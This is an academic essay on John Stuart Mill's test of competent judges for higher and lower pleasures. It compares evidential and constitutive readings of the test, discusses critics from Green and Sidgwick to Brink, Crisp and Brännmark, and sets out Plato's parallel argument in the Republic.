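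The comparison settles little, because philosophers disagree in the same way about that later argument. Tim Mawson assumes that, for Mill, people's actual desires make the ultimate end worthy. He thinks this view will appeal to naturalists, who want to explain values by natural facts such as those of psychology.

### The sense of dignity and Green's argument

After stating the test, Mill tries to explain why the judges would never sink to a lower kind of life. He mentions pride and the love of liberty, power and excitement, but thinks the best name for the motive is "a sense of dignity". He says everyone has it in some form, roughly in proportion to their higher faculties, and that people who have it strongly cannot desire, for more than a moment, anything that conflicts with it.

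Someone who refuses to become a fool because she thinks it beneath her seems to believe that the fool's life is worse, and to refuse it for that reason. She does not suppose that her refusal makes it worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the main ground for the evidential reading and credits the point to T. H. Green (1836–1882), an Oxford philosopher who criticised utilitarianism in *Prolegomena to Ethics*.

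In his attack on hedonism, Green agreed that pleasures differ in kind, since nobody pretends that a drunkard's pleasures are the same as those of a man of refined taste, but he asked what entitles a hedonist to call one kind better. He thought readers accept Mill's appeal to the judges because they already believe that a person who uses his higher faculties is better in himself. A hedonist cannot assume this. He can argue that a person is worth more for producing more pleasure, but not that a pleasure is worth more because a better person pursues it. Without that assumption, the judge's choice proves at most that the life of effort gives *him* more pleasure, not that it would give more to someone else, who may enjoy animal pleasures more intensely than the judge ever has.

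Green then considered what kind of motive the sense of dignity could be. If it is a desire, it can hardly be part of happiness in the hedonist's sense, because an unsatisfied desire is painful. If it is a pleasant emotion, such as enjoying one's own superiority, a Benthamite can explain the judges' preference without mentioning quality. Philosophy gives its readers the pleasure of self-respect as well as the pleasure of philosophy, and two pleasures are more than one. A self-satisfied fool may also feel just as superior, with less discontent. Green concluded that Mill had in mind "a desire to be worthy", which is not a desire for pleasure at all. That desire is also uncomfortably close to the feeling of moral obligation, which Mill had told his judges to leave aside.

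Green thought Mill missed this because he confused the object of a desire with the pleasure of satisfying it. Green's own example is Iago, who wants to see Othello ruined. Iago will be pleased when it happens, but only because he already wanted it, and he was not after the pleasure. Similarly, a woman who wants to be worthy will be unhappy if she fails, but this does not show that she wanted happiness.

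Green's argument makes it hard to believe that the judges are only measuring pleasure, but it supports the evidential reading less than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests. According to the encyclopedia, Mill's remark about dignity implies that the judges see a value in higher activities that depends neither on the pleasure they bring nor on anyone's desiring them. Green agreed about pleasure, holding that a thing is pleasant because it is good rather than the reverse. But he defined the good in general as what satisfies some desire, so this part of his argument leaves open whether desires make things good. He also distinguished the true good from the apparent one, and thought that people could find lasting satisfaction only in fully realising their capabilities. That standard goes beyond what anyone happens to want, but Green did not derive it from Mill's remark.

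People can also feel strongly that something is beneath them when there is nothing wrong with it. A gentleman of Mill's time might have been ashamed to carry his own luggage. His sense of dignity explains why he hires a porter, but it does not show that porters live a lower kind of life. Mill introduces his list of motives by saying we may give "what explanation we please" of the judges' unwillingness, so he may have thought their preference counted whatever its cause.

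### The parallel with the *Euthyphro*

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro proposes that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first, and Socrates points out that their love then cannot be what makes it pious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of Mill's judges as demigods. If they prefer poetry because it is better, their preference cannot be what makes it better. If they prefer it for no reason, it is hard to see why anyone should defer to them.

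A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that the gods might love certain acts because they are kind, and that their love might then make those acts pious. The gods would have a reason for their love other than the acts' already being pious. In the same way, the judges might prefer poetry because it is absorbing and varied, and their preference might make it the better pleasure. This position is consistent, but one wonders why being absorbing and varied is not enough to make poetry better without the judges' preference. It also fits badly with Mill's account of dignity, because the judges would be refusing the fool's life as unworthy of them when it was unworthy only because people like them refused it.

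The constitutive reading seems especially odd when applied to Ellen. A doctor may know better than she does what is good for her, because the doctor knows facts about her body. It is much less clear how strangers' preferences could make a life among her roses worse *for her*. The encyclopedia makes a related point about pleasure, that what is more pleasurable for a competent judge is not a safe guide to what would be more pleasurable for someone who is not one. This is also a problem for the evidential reading, but only because it weakens the evidence, and knowing more about Ellen might fix that.

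The choice between the readings also affects what kind of theory we attribute to Mill. If the judges' preferences make things good, and what they prefer is pleasure, Mill could be a hedonist about which things are good and a desire theorist about why they are good. The encyclopedia rejects this combination, mainly because of the dignity passage, and interprets Mill as a perfectionist about well-being who treats the judges' preference as evidence of what is good. That interpretation also depends on treating higher pleasures as activities, not feelings.

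### Whether "quality" is an empty word

If the judges detect that one pleasure is better than another, we would expect Mill to explain what they detect. Michael Hauskeller, a critic whom Saunders discusses, complains that he never does. Hauskeller thinks "higher quality" here just means "more valuable", so saying that poetry is more valuable because its quality is higher explains nothing. By contrast, someone who calls one car better than another can usually add that it is faster, safer or longer-lasting.

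Saunders replies that these features, even when we can measure them, are not amounts of car. A driver who prefers a Toyota to a Hyundai does not think the Toyota is *more car*. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks differences of quality must really be differences of quantity, but it does not supply the features Hauskeller found missing. Saunders suggests that the judges may prefer poetry because they consider it nobler. He recognises that we would then need to explain how a nobler pleasure can be better as a pleasure.

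Mill was more specific about the pleasures of the imagination. In a note to his father's *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*, which Miller quotes, he discussed the art critic John Ruskin's theory that beautiful things suggest lofty ideas, such as infinity, unity, repose and purity. Ruskin thought our response to these ideas was a basic fact about human nature, but Mill explained it by association. On Miller's interpretation, people come to associate pleasure with these attributes through imperfect examples, and a great painting or a fine landscape then leads them to imagine the attributes in a perfection they have never experienced. Mill added that the lower pleasures do not have this effect. A judge who prefers the painting to a good dinner can therefore point to something the dinner lacks. But Miller finds no comparable explanation for the pleasures of the intellect, the ones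 that matter in Ellen's case. A sceptic can also ask why lifting the imagination should make a pleasure worth more.

On the constitutive reading, Hauskeller's complaint is easy to answer, because "of higher quality" just means "preferred by competent judges". This gives the phrase a definite meaning, but a pleasure's higher quality then can't explain why the judges prefer it. Hauskeller rejects the constitutive reading, so he would not accept this answer on Mill's behalf.

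### Hume's true judges

David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) contains the same ambiguity. Hume wrote that the joint verdict of "true judges" is the standard of taste and beauty. This sounds as if their verdict makes a thing beautiful, which agrees with his view that beauty lies in people's sentiments, not in objects. Yet he illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote* in which the judges discover something that was already there. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel, and one notices a hint of leather while the other notices a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom.

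Hume reconciled the two ideas by holding that certain qualities in objects are "fitted by nature" to produce particular feelings in people with sound faculties. On this view beauty depends on human minds in general, but not on whether a good judge is looking. He compared beauty with colour, since we take a thing's true colour to be the one it appears to have in daylight to a healthy eye. A tomato in a closed cupboard is still red in this sense, because it would look red if somebody took it out.

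Mill might have accepted a similar account of quality. In 1865 he defined matter as a permanent possibility of sensation, roughly meaning that a table in an empty room consists in the sensations people would have if they went in. But in *Utilitarianism* he appealed to what experienced people actually prefer, and did not apply this idea to higher pleasures.

### A population without competent judges

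Imagine an island whose people once had schools, a library and a theatre. Over several generations they voluntarily gave these up, and they now use their higher faculties very little. They fish, eat well, sleep in the sun and want nothing else. One old woman still remembers studying and acting in plays. She enjoys the islanders' life as much as they do, but she thinks the old life was better. When she dies, nobody is left who remembers it.

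On the evidential reading, her death does not change the value of either life. If the old life was better while she was alive, it is still better, and the islanders are missing something. But no one on the island can now attest to this. The islanders all say that their own life is best, which proves nothing because they have experienced no other. Mill thought everyone has some sense of dignity, so they may feel a faint unease, but they cannot compare the two lives from that alone. If the old woman left a diary, they can read her verdict but cannot check it against their own experience.

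The simplest form of the constitutive reading counts only the preferences of living judges. On this version, there is no longer any fact about which life is better, because no living judge prefers either one. The islanders are therefore missing nothing. A ruler could stop depriving them of higher pleasures either by reopening the schools or by waiting for the last person who remembered them to die. Anyone who believes that people can be deprived of something without knowing it should reject this version.

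One way to repair it is to count the preferences of judges who have died. If the preferences of the old woman and the judges before her still count, the islanders may be worse off than their ancestors were. Millgram thinks Mill makes a similar move in his argument for the principle of utility, by relying on later generations coming to desire the general happiness even though most people in Mill's day did not. But counting past and future judges does not help with a people who have never had any judges and never will.

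A more general repair is to count the preferences that judges *would* have had. The islanders' life is then worse if islanders who had come to know both lives would have preferred the old one. Hume's comparison with colour suggests that this is a respectable way of thinking, but nobody can ask hypothetical judges what they prefer. Mill rested his case on what he called an "unquestionable fact" about people who know both kinds of life, and a doubtful Benthamite could at least ask such people. With this amendment there is a fact about which life is better, but the islanders are no better placed to discover it than on the evidential reading.

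We also have to decide what the imagined judges are like. An islander who learned to read from a devoted grandmother might prefer study to the beach. If she had discovered the same books alone, she might have enjoyed them just as much and still preferred the beach. If we count only the preference of the islander her grandmother taught, because we think that upbringing made her better at recognising what is worth having, we assume that some things are worth having whatever anyone prefers. That returns us to the evidential reading. If we choose her upbringing for some other reason, we have to explain why it should have any authority over the islanders. Choosing the judges is easier for colour, because people largely agree about what counts as daylight and a healthy eye.

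Something must also explain why the imagined judges would prefer the old life, presumably facts about what study and acting are like and what human beings are like. These facts are true of the islanders now, and one might reasonably think that the facts, rather than the imaginary vote, make the old life better for them. A defender of the amendment can answer that such facts matter only because of how people would respond to them, just as the surface of a tomato makes it red only because of how it looks to us. The two readings then differ over what would follow if human nature changed so much that everyone who knew both lives preferred the beach. On the amended constitutive reading, the beach would offer the better life, whereas on the evidential reading, the judges might all have become worse at telling which life is better.

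## The argument from people's welfare to the exercise of their faculties

Mill wanted the judges' preference to support a conclusion about people like Ellen and the islanders, who have not compared the two kinds of life. He never set out the steps in between, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Of two lives, the one that competent judges prefer is better for the person who lives it.
2. Competent judges prefer the life that uses the higher faculties, even when it brings more discontent.
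3. They prefer it for that use, and not for the feelings that come with it or the effects that follow from it.
4. What is better for the judges is also better for people who never became judges.

If all four claims are true, using the higher faculties is part of what makes a life good for anyone who has them, and people who leave theirs unused lose something, even if they are content.

Premise 1 turns a fact about some people's preferences into a claim about welfare. Desire theorists who count only informed desires can accept it, because the judges know what they are choosing between. Perfectionists about well-being can accept it if the judges are good at recognising what is worth doing. Even a Benthamite can accept it if the judges compare only amounts of pleasure. But the premise is ambiguous. If "the person who lives it" means anyone at all, premise 1 already covers the islanders and premise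 4 adds nothing. Mill often wrote as if it meant anyone. Since the judges know best what suits people like themselves, it is safer to read premise 1 as a claim about the judges' own lives and use premise 4 to extend it to other people.

Premise 2 is a psychological claim, so people with any theory of welfare can accept it. Brännmark (2007), in *Pleasure, Preference, and Happiness*, calls it Mill's conjecture and remarks that one might well question it, though Mill declared it unquestionable. We can suppose for now that it is true.

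Premise 3 determines what Ellen has lost. Suppose the judges prefer mathematics for the elation of finishing a proof. Then Ellen missed that elation, and a drug that gave her the same elation without any proof would have made up for it. If the judges prefer mathematics for the thinking itself, the drug would not have helped. Bentham could not accept premise 3, because he thought an activity was worth only the pleasure it brings. A desire theorist can accept it, since people often want to do a thing and not merely to feel as if they were doing it. Without premise 3, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that people with idle faculties miss certain pleasures they cannot get any other way.

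### Pleasures as feelings and pleasures as activities

Whether Mill accepted premise 3 depends partly on what he meant by a pleasure. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Mill, David Brink points out that the word has two senses. A woman who says that surfing is her greatest pleasure means an activity, which Brink calls an objective pleasure. If she says that she felt a rush of pleasure as she caught the wave, she means a feeling, which he calls a subjective pleasure.

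Brink finds that by "pleasures" Mill often means activities. Later in *Utilitarianism* Mill counts music, virtue and health as pleasures, and none of these is a feeling. Mill's judges prefer a "manner of existence", which is not a feeling either. Brink also appeals to Mill's reply to the Benthamites, who had argued that mental pleasures last longer and cost less. Brink thinks they were defending pursuits such as reading poetry, and that Mill claimed these same pursuits were also intrinsically better. This last argument is the least secure, because a feeling can also last long and cost little.

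Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, also points to Mill's description of a happy life as one of many and various pleasures, "with a decided predominance of the active over the passive". Gibbs takes the passive pleasures to be those that soothe or amuse, and the active ones to be activities that need hard work, close attention and perseverance. He suggests that Hume is more entertaining to read than Kant, but that a serious student may relish Kant's difficulty more than Hume's charm. Such a student enjoys something that may do very little to comfort him.

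Crisp, in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, leans instead toward reading Mill's pleasures as pleasant experiences, as they were for Bentham. He notes that Mill regularly pairs pleasures with pains. Someone who loves punting and hates housework can call punting one of his pleasures, but he would not call housework one of his pains. If Mill's pains are unpleasant experiences, his pleasures are presumably pleasant ones. Crisp holds this view only tentatively, because Mill never distinguished activities from experiences.

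The wording does not settle the dispute for either side. Skorupski, in *Mill's Progressive Principles*, a review of Brink's 2013 book of the same name, gives the example of walking in the hills. A man who walks because he enjoys it is not using the walk as a means to something else, and he can say that the walk is part of his happiness. A hedonist can agree, since the man takes pleasure in exercising his body and mind, and his enjoyment makes the walk one of his pleasures.

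So premise 3 may be false even if the judges prefer an activity. To establish it, we would also have to know whether they would still want the activity if they got no enjoyment from it, and whether they would give it up if they could have the enjoyment without it. Mill didn't ask his judges either question. He wrote that all desirable things are desirable either for the pleasure in them or as a means to pleasure, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3 unless "pleasure" there covers the activity too.

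### The man guided in a good path

Brink (1992), in *Mill's Deliberative Utilitarianism*, argued that Mill consistently rejected hedonism and took happiness to consist mainly in exercising one's rational capacities. On this reading, premise 3 is true of the judges because they see that using those capacities makes a life better.

Much of the evidence comes from *On Liberty* (1859), where Mill says his arguments will rest on utility in a broad sense that includes "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". Brink interprets this using *A System of Logic*, in which Mill ties moral responsibility to self-mastery. Brink thinks people are progressive beings because they can ask whether their desires are appropriate and govern their conduct by the answer. If people's happiness should reflect the sort of beings they are, then activities that use this ability would be its main ingredient.

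In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill compares a man who chooses his own plan of life with one who lets the world choose it for him. The first has to observe, foresee, judge, decide, and keep to his decision, while the second needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. Mill admits that the second man might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without exercising any of the first man's powers, but he asks what will be "his comparative worth as a human being".

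Mill comes closer to testing premise 3 here than anywhere in *Utilitarianism*. People usually want others to think for themselves because those who don't are easily led into trouble. Mill removes that reason by supposing that the man is guided along a good path and comes to no harm. If the man is still worse off, it must be because of how he lives, not where he ends up. But Mill does not suppose that the two men enjoy their lives equally, so a hedonist can reply that the guided man misses the pleasure of making up his own mind.

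Mill's word "worth" raises a further difficulty. A soldier who dies at twenty holding a bridge may be worth more as a human being than a deserter who lives contentedly to eighty, but few people would say that the soldier had the better life *for him*. Taken by itself, Mill's question seems to be about excellence. Brink has good reason to connect it with welfare, since Mill had promised to argue from utility alone. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, adds that in the same chapter Mill treats individuality as part of well-being and not just a means to it. So Mill probably did think that the guided man was worse off, but a perfectionist about excellence could ask the same question.

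Clark also reads Mill as a perfectionist about well-being, but he starts from Mill's *Autobiography* (1873). At twenty Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and realised that he would not. His father had trained his intellect relentlessly from early childhood, but Clark thinks this education left Mill's capacities for emotional and aesthetic response undeveloped. In Clark's view, Mill recovered by developing them, first through Wordsworth's poems and then through Harriet Taylor, whom he later married.

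A hedonist can explain the same story by saying that political work stopped giving Mill pleasure and that he was lucky enough to find that poetry and love did. Clark answers that Mill saw the change as a discovery of needs his upbringing had neglected, not as a move from one arbitrary set of desires to another. That is a fair description of the *Autobiography*, but it doesn't exclude hedonism, since a man can also discover that he has been looking for pleasure in the wrong places. Clark admits that he has not exactly argued that love and poetry are good for us, and that he is unsure how such an argument would go.

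Brink and Clark emphasise different faculties, which affects what they could say about Ellen. If deliberating about one's own life matters most, she may have done all that is required, since she chose her life and was free to choose another. If emotional and aesthetic sensibility matters most, her friends and her garden may give it plenty of exercise. She has suffered a serious loss only if the more demanding uses of the intellect matter too, or if people have to develop their particular gifts as well as the capacities they share. Clark accepts the second condition, because he thinks people flourish by developing their individual potential as well as their human potential.

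### Sidgwick, Bradley and Moore's dilemma

Mill professed to be a hedonist, but many critics thought his claims about quality were inconsistent with hedonism. Suppose the judges find poetry a better pleasure than push-pin. If poetry gives them more pleasure, the difference in quality is only a difference in quantity, and Mill has made no advance on Bentham. If it does not, something other than pleasure makes poetry better, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

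Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the next generation, argued that if we are seeking only pleasure, "we must evidently always prefer the more pleasant pleasure to the less pleasant". Any other choice would mean that we were also aiming at something else. Mill could reply that intellectual pleasures are more pleasant, but that would reduce quality to quantity, which Brännmark thinks F. H. Bradley saw perhaps most clearly. Moore pressed the other half of the dilemma, that if quality is separate from quantity, Mill must value something besides pleasure.

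In 1955 D. D. Raphael, whose argument Gibbs reports, tried to show from Mill's own premises that the judges can detect only the quantity of pleasure. The judges show which pleasure is of higher quality by preferring it. To prefer something is to desire it more strongly, and Mill held that to desire something more strongly is to find it more pleasant. Being more pleasant is a matter of degree, so the pleasures of higher quality must be the ones the judges find greater in amount.

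Gibbs replies that, for Mill, a pleasure can have a higher value as a pleasure without being longer or more intense, though we don't usually separate these ideas in ordinary speech. Gold is similarly preferable in kind to silver, even if a large amount of silver may be worth more than a little gold. The comparison makes Mill's position intelligible. But we can explain what makes a metal gold without mentioning its price, whereas Mill still needs to explain what makes a pleasure worth more per unit.

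### Replies on behalf of a hedonist Mill

Jonathan Riley holds that higher pleasures are infinitely superior to lower ones, which offers a way to accept the first half of the dilemma. If a difference in quality amounts to an infinite difference in pleasure, a hedonist has every reason to care about it, and Mill has still gone beyond Bentham, who dealt only in finite amounts. Saunders rejects Riley's view, and experience seems to count against it too. An infinite difference ought to be easy to notice, but someone reading Hegel with mild interest does not seem to be having infinitely more pleasure than someone enjoying a good dinner.

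Crisp thinks that the dilemma begs the question. He separates two claims that hedonists make, that only pleasurable experiences are good for people and that these experiences are good solely because they are pleasurable. He calls the combination full hedonism and attributes it to Mill. For Bentham, a pleasure that lasts four minutes is worth more than the same pleasure lasting two, but duration only affects how much the pleasure is worth and is not a second good alongside it. In Crisp's view, Mill can say the same about being mental or noble. If asked why a noble pleasure should be worth more, Mill can answer that it just is, much as Bentham had no explanation of why pleasure is good at all.

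The answer is consistent, but Bentham's brute fact is easier to accept than Mill's. A pleasure that lasts twice as long plainly contains more of whatever made the first half good, but it isn't clear that a noble pleasure contains more of anything except nobility. Crisp himself finds a gap here. He asks why nobility, if it can make an experience more enjoyable and so more valuable, can't also add some value to an experience that nobody enjoys. Mill would not allow this, and Crisp concludes that Mill's theory of welfare is too narrow.

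Sturgeon, in *Mill's Hedonism*, also defends Mill's consistency, although he finds hedonism implausible and does not want to rescue it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his solution, how great a pleasure is depends on both its quality and what Mill called its quantity, meaning its intensity and duration. Similarly, a field's area depends on its width as well as its length, so the shorter of two fields can be the larger. Mill's judges can then follow Sidgwick's advice and always choose the greater pleasure, even when it is less intense and shorter.

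Brink objects that it is unclear why a feeling should be more pleasurable because it comes from the higher faculties. He adds that Mill's judges prefer the higher pleasures even though they know these bring more discontent, which suggests that even the judges may not find them more pleasurable. The second objection is weak, because discontent can accompany a pleasure without reducing it. Crisp observes that people enjoy struggling painfully over the last ridge to a summit. The first objection is harder to meet, and Sturgeon's distinction between the two factors is not enough to answer it.

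Hauskeller suggests, as part of an answer, that human pleasures may differ from animal ones in how they feel as well as in their source, and that a hedonist can recognise as many kinds of feeling as there are. Skorupski goes further. He thinks a hedonist need only hold that a pleasure's desirability depends on its intrinsic properties as a pleasure, and he counts what a pleasure is *about* among these. The pleasure of following a proof is a pleasure in the proof, and without the proof it would be a different pleasure. Yet Sidgwick could accept all this and still ask why pleasure in a proof should be better, as pleasure, than equal pleasure in a bath. Skorupski's view also doesn't establish premise 3, because a man who wrongly thinks he has proved a theorem takes pleasure in a proof too.

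These replies clear Mill of contradiction, but a full hedonist who adopts one of them has to give up premise 3. Skorupski makes the same point in describing the hedonist version of Mill's perfectionism, on which developing one's potential is desirable because it gives access to more desirable forms of pleasure. He doubts that the choice between this version and Brink's matters much for Mill's politics, since both give society the same reasons to protect liberty and encourage development. He is probably right, but the two versions can have different implications for individuals. If Ellen would have found mathematical research tedious and joyless, she was right to avoid it on the hedonist version, but on Brink's reading she may still have lost something.

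An intermediate position, which Beaumont calls partial hedonism, holds that only pleasures are good but that other things can help make them good. A partial hedonist can therefore say that the pleasure of mathematics is better than that of gardening because it uses more of the intellect. He can also accept a qualified form of premise 3, on which using one's faculties makes a life better only when one enjoys it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson complains that any appeal to quality is an appeal to the value of something other than pleasure, and a partial hedonist more or less admits this.

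### Brännmark's compromise

Brännmark tries to keep Mill a hedonist by adopting the constitutive reading, on which the judges' preference makes a pleasure better. He relies on a distinction that Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg drew between two theories of preference. On the first, the satisfaction of preferences is what is good, while on the second, the things people prefer are good because people prefer them. The second theory is compatible with hedonism, because if everyone who is sufficiently informed and reflective ultimately wants only pleasure, then pleasure is the only thing that is good for people.

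Brännmark then explains quality in the same way. He treats it as a brute fact about competent judges that they prefer some pleasures to others that are just as long and intense. A pleasure's higher quality consists in being preferred in this way, so the pleasure contains no extra ingredient for Sidgwick or Moore to object to. Brännmark does not claim that Mill held this theory, since he doubts that Mill ever considered the difference between preferences that detect value and preferences that create it.

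This account also requires giving up premise 3. Brännmark says that the higher faculties help cause the judges' preferences but are not part of their content. The judges want pleasure, and minds like theirs happen to want some pleasures more. But he also says that the judges hold certain pleasures especially dear because these are connected with human ideals. If that connection is their reason for preferring a pleasure, and not merely a cause of the preference, they value something besides pleasure and the dilemma returns.

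By the end of the paper, Brännmark is unsure that the compromise is enough. Part of him is drawn to a miserable Socratic life over a fool's idyllic one, and he suspects that this part is the more insightful one. But he cannot decide whether he thinks the Socratic life is good for the person living it or only admires it, as one might admire a tragedy on stage.

### From the judges to everyone else

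The fool knows only one side, which is a good reason to ignore his opinion but not a reason to think that what suits Socrates would suit the fool. Gibbs compares "pleasant" with "useful". A pocket-knife is more useful to Robinson Crusoe than the ability to speak French, but French is more useful to someone who lives in Paris. Gibbs's point is mainly about circumstances; a hungry metaphysician, for instance, would rather have dinner than metaphysics. But he accepts that what people enjoy also depends on their interests and capacities.

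Mill's requirements for his judges make the difficulty worse. If 100 people study advanced mathematics, 20 of them come to enjoy it, and 18 of those 20 prefer it to an easier life they have also enjoyed, then 90 per cent of the judges favour mathematics. But Mill's test excludes the other 80 people, because he counts only those who can enjoy both. The result is good evidence about people who can enjoy mathematics, and almost none about the rest. Crisp accepts this consequence on Mill's behalf, saying that people who get no enjoyment from reading philosophy cannot gain anything from it.

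Brännmark offers a formula for applying the judges' verdict to other people. The quantity of a pleasure depends on the person who has it, and its quality on how a competent judge would rank a pleasure of that type. Its value to the person is the quantity adjusted for the quality. If the judges count mathematical pleasure double, Ellen's 300 units a year from mathematics would again have been worth 600, more than the 500 she has now. Her sister has the same present life but little talent, and would have had only 40 units from mathematics. Under the same ranking, these would have been worth 80, so she was right to stay in the garden.

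The formula can also lower the value of what people already enjoy. If the fool delights in something that would mean nothing to a competent judge, his delight has no value on Brännmark's theory, and a perfectly satisfied fool might have no happiness. Brännmark calls this a stark assessment and thinks it is unlikely to be true of anyone, but he accepts that his theory allows it. This is an odd result for a hedonist, because the fool does feel the pleasure, and it seems worth something to him even if it would bore Socrates.

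Premise 4 becomes more plausible if it covers only people who have the higher faculties but have not developed them. The argument needs no more than this, since people who lack a faculty cannot leave it unused. Mill thought that nearly everyone starts out in this position. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which in most people dies easily for lack of nourishment. Ellen had a rare gift, so at sixteen she already shared the relevant faculty with the judges, and what they found in mathematics is some evidence of what she would have found. An informed-desire theorist can likewise treat the judges' preferences as a guide to what Ellen would have wanted if she had known more.

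Even so, the evidence is about the life that was open to her at sixteen. By fifty her gift may have faded, and taking up research now might only frustrate her. She could have lost something by giving up mathematics and still have no reason to go back to it.

Gibbs quotes a remark of Aristotle's that supports premise 4 more directly. Aristotle says that nobody would choose to live his whole life with a child's mind, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. Such a man could not be a competent judge, and he might be perfectly happy. Most of us would still think his condition a misfortune for him, and not only for his family. Everyone who makes this judgement has an adult mind and may be attached to it. But the judgement doesn't seem to depend on thinking that the man would dislike his life, or even that he would get less pleasure from it than other people get from theirs.

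Perfectionists have the simplest defence of premise 4. Clark compares a human life with that of an oak, which succeeds by growing from an acorn into a healthy, spreading tree. If human beings have a similar path of development, then what is good for the judges is good for others because they are all human, whatever anyone prefers. But anyone who knows what that path is can tell what is good for people without consulting the judges. Hedonists and desire theorists, unlike perfectionists, therefore need Mill's judges, but they find it hard to apply the verdict to people who differ from the judges.

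### What kind of perfectionism follows

If the argument succeeds, it supports perfectionism about well-being but not perfectionism about excellence. Premise 1 is about what is better for the person who lives a life, and the other premises do not introduce a kind of value that benefits nobody. Skorupski makes the same point about Brink's Mill, who takes excellence to be at least part of happiness, not something to pursue regardless of it. However, the argument does not quite establish perfectionism about well-being, because the four premises show only that using human capacities is one part of a person's good, not that it is the whole or the main part. How large a part it is depends on how strongly the judges prefer it.

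Skorupski also distinguishes the desirable from the admirable. He points out that Mill used pleasure to measure only desirability, and that on Mill's principles the evidence that something is admirable would be that people admire it. Skorupski uses this distinction to reconcile hedonism with the sense of dignity that Mill attributed to the judges. People tend to want more of what they are proud of, so the judges' sense of dignity can influence what they desire without becoming a second measure of happiness.

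But the same distinction casts doubt on premise 1. One can admire a hermit's self-discipline and be glad not to share his life. If a judge prefers mathematics because she admires mathematicians, her preference may show that their life is excellent rather than that it is good for her. Mill told the judges to disregard any feeling of moral obligation, but he did not tell them to disregard admiration. He would have had to do that to keep the argument about welfare, and it is doubtful that a judge with a strong sense of dignity could set her admiration aside.

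### If the judges preferred ease

The conclusion also depends on what the judges happen to choose. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people who had spent years at both mathematics and gardening, and enjoyed both, chose a life of gardening. By premise 1 that would be the better life for them, and by premise 4 it would be better for other people too. The mathematicians would then be missing something, however satisfied they were with their research. Mill could not object to this reasoning, because it is his own and only the judges' choice has changed. Brännmark draws a similar lesson from his own theory. He thinks that to choose between Mill's hedonism and a view like Aristotle's, on which several things are good for people, we must study human psychology and find out what the most competent judges would want.

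Other perfectionists' views do not depend on the result. Clark, drawing on Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993), describes a theory on which the human good is the full development of the capacities most central to human life. On this theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A perfectionist of Hurka's kind would conclude that the 90 judges had chosen the worse life. He might add that this is unsurprising, since people often prefer what is easy, just as they prefer sugar to vegetables. Because his view does not rest on the judges' preferences, an unfavourable survey would not refute it, but he also cannot use a favourable one to persuade a Benthamite. He needs another argument that developing a capacity is good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it.

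Brink's Mill, who does appeal to the judges, would have to decide whether he was wrong about happiness or the judges were wrong about their own lives. He could reasonably decide that the judges were wrong if he had independent grounds for thinking them lazy or corrupted. But if he would decide this however many judges there were and however carefully they had chosen, their preference was never his reason for believing that people are better off using their faculties.

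## Whether anyone can know both kinds of life

Mill assumed that some people know both a life that uses the higher faculties and one that does not. Plato, who gave a similar argument more than two thousand years earlier, thought that philosophers know both.

### Plato's best judge

In book 9 of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes three kinds of people, who love wisdom, honour or money above everything else. Each will say that his own life is the most pleasant. The lover of money thinks learning is worthless unless it makes money. The lover of honour thinks the pleasure of money is vulgar and that learning is "mere fume and moonshine" unless it brings him honour. The philosopher thinks the other two are far from true pleasure.

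Socrates says that a good judge of this dispute needs experience, intelligence and skill in discussion, and that the philosopher has the most of all three. The philosopher has tasted the pleasures of gain since childhood, and he knows the pleasure of honour because rich, brave and wise people all receive some of it when they succeed. But only he has tasted the pleasure of contemplating what is real. Socrates therefore accepts the philosopher's ranking, which puts the life of learning first, the life of honour second and the life of gain last.

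Gibbs finds Mill's argument closely parallel to Plato's. Both ask which life is more pleasant, leaving aside which is nobler, and both trust people who combine wide experience with reflection. Paul Shorey, a translator of the *Republic*, thought Mill had taken the argument directly from Plato. Gibbs is less sure, because Mill reread all of Plato in Greek for a review in 1865 and seems not to have noticed how much Plato's passage resembled his own recently published argument. Gibbs also points out that Plato does not make Mill's concession about the satisfied fool.

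The obvious objection is that Socrates has eaten and drunk, but he has never been a contented fool. Suppose he spends a day as the fool does, with a long breakfast, some gossip, a game of dice and a nap. He might be bored by noon or enjoy the rest. Either way, he does not learn what the day is like for the fool, who is not resting from anything and has no arguments to return to.

Franklin, in *Pleasure and Subjectivity in the Republic IX ‘Authority Argument’ (580d3-583a10)*, argues that Plato's own psychology makes this objection stronger. On Franklin's reading, the part of the soul that rules a person affects how he enjoys everything he does. A glutton and a philosopher may like the same dish, but the glutton thinks eating is the best thing in life, while the philosopher thinks it is a minor necessity. The philosopher would therefore have to become a glutton to have the glutton's pleasure.

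Defenders of Plato, such as Julia Annas and C. D. C. Reeve, reply that he is comparing whole lives. Tastes in food may be personal, but experience and careful reasoning can show whether a way of life becomes boring or brings a lot of frustration. Franklin answers that if Plato is comparing whole lives, it hardly matters that the philosopher has enjoyed food and honour since he was young. Franklin imagines a successful executive who loves money. She lives comfortably, suffers little and finds philosophy dull, as she always will. She has not miscalculated when she says she enjoys her own life more than she would enjoy the philosopher's.

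Franklin's solution is that a person's enjoyment can reflect more or less accurately how pleasant a thing really is. An expert may hear a sonata better than a novice and so get more of its pleasure, whereas the executive gets more pleasure from profit than profit really contains. The philosopher need not have been rich to recognise this. He has drunk when he was very thirsty and found company when he was lonely, so he knows how an earlier lack can exaggerate a pleasure. But this solution depends on Socrates' next argument, which defines pleasure as being filled with what suits our nature. Mill could not easily adopt it, because he wanted the judges' experience to settle which pleasures are better. If we first need a theory of true pleasure to decide whose experience to trust, the theory settles this more than the judges' experience does.

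### Full-information accounts of well-being

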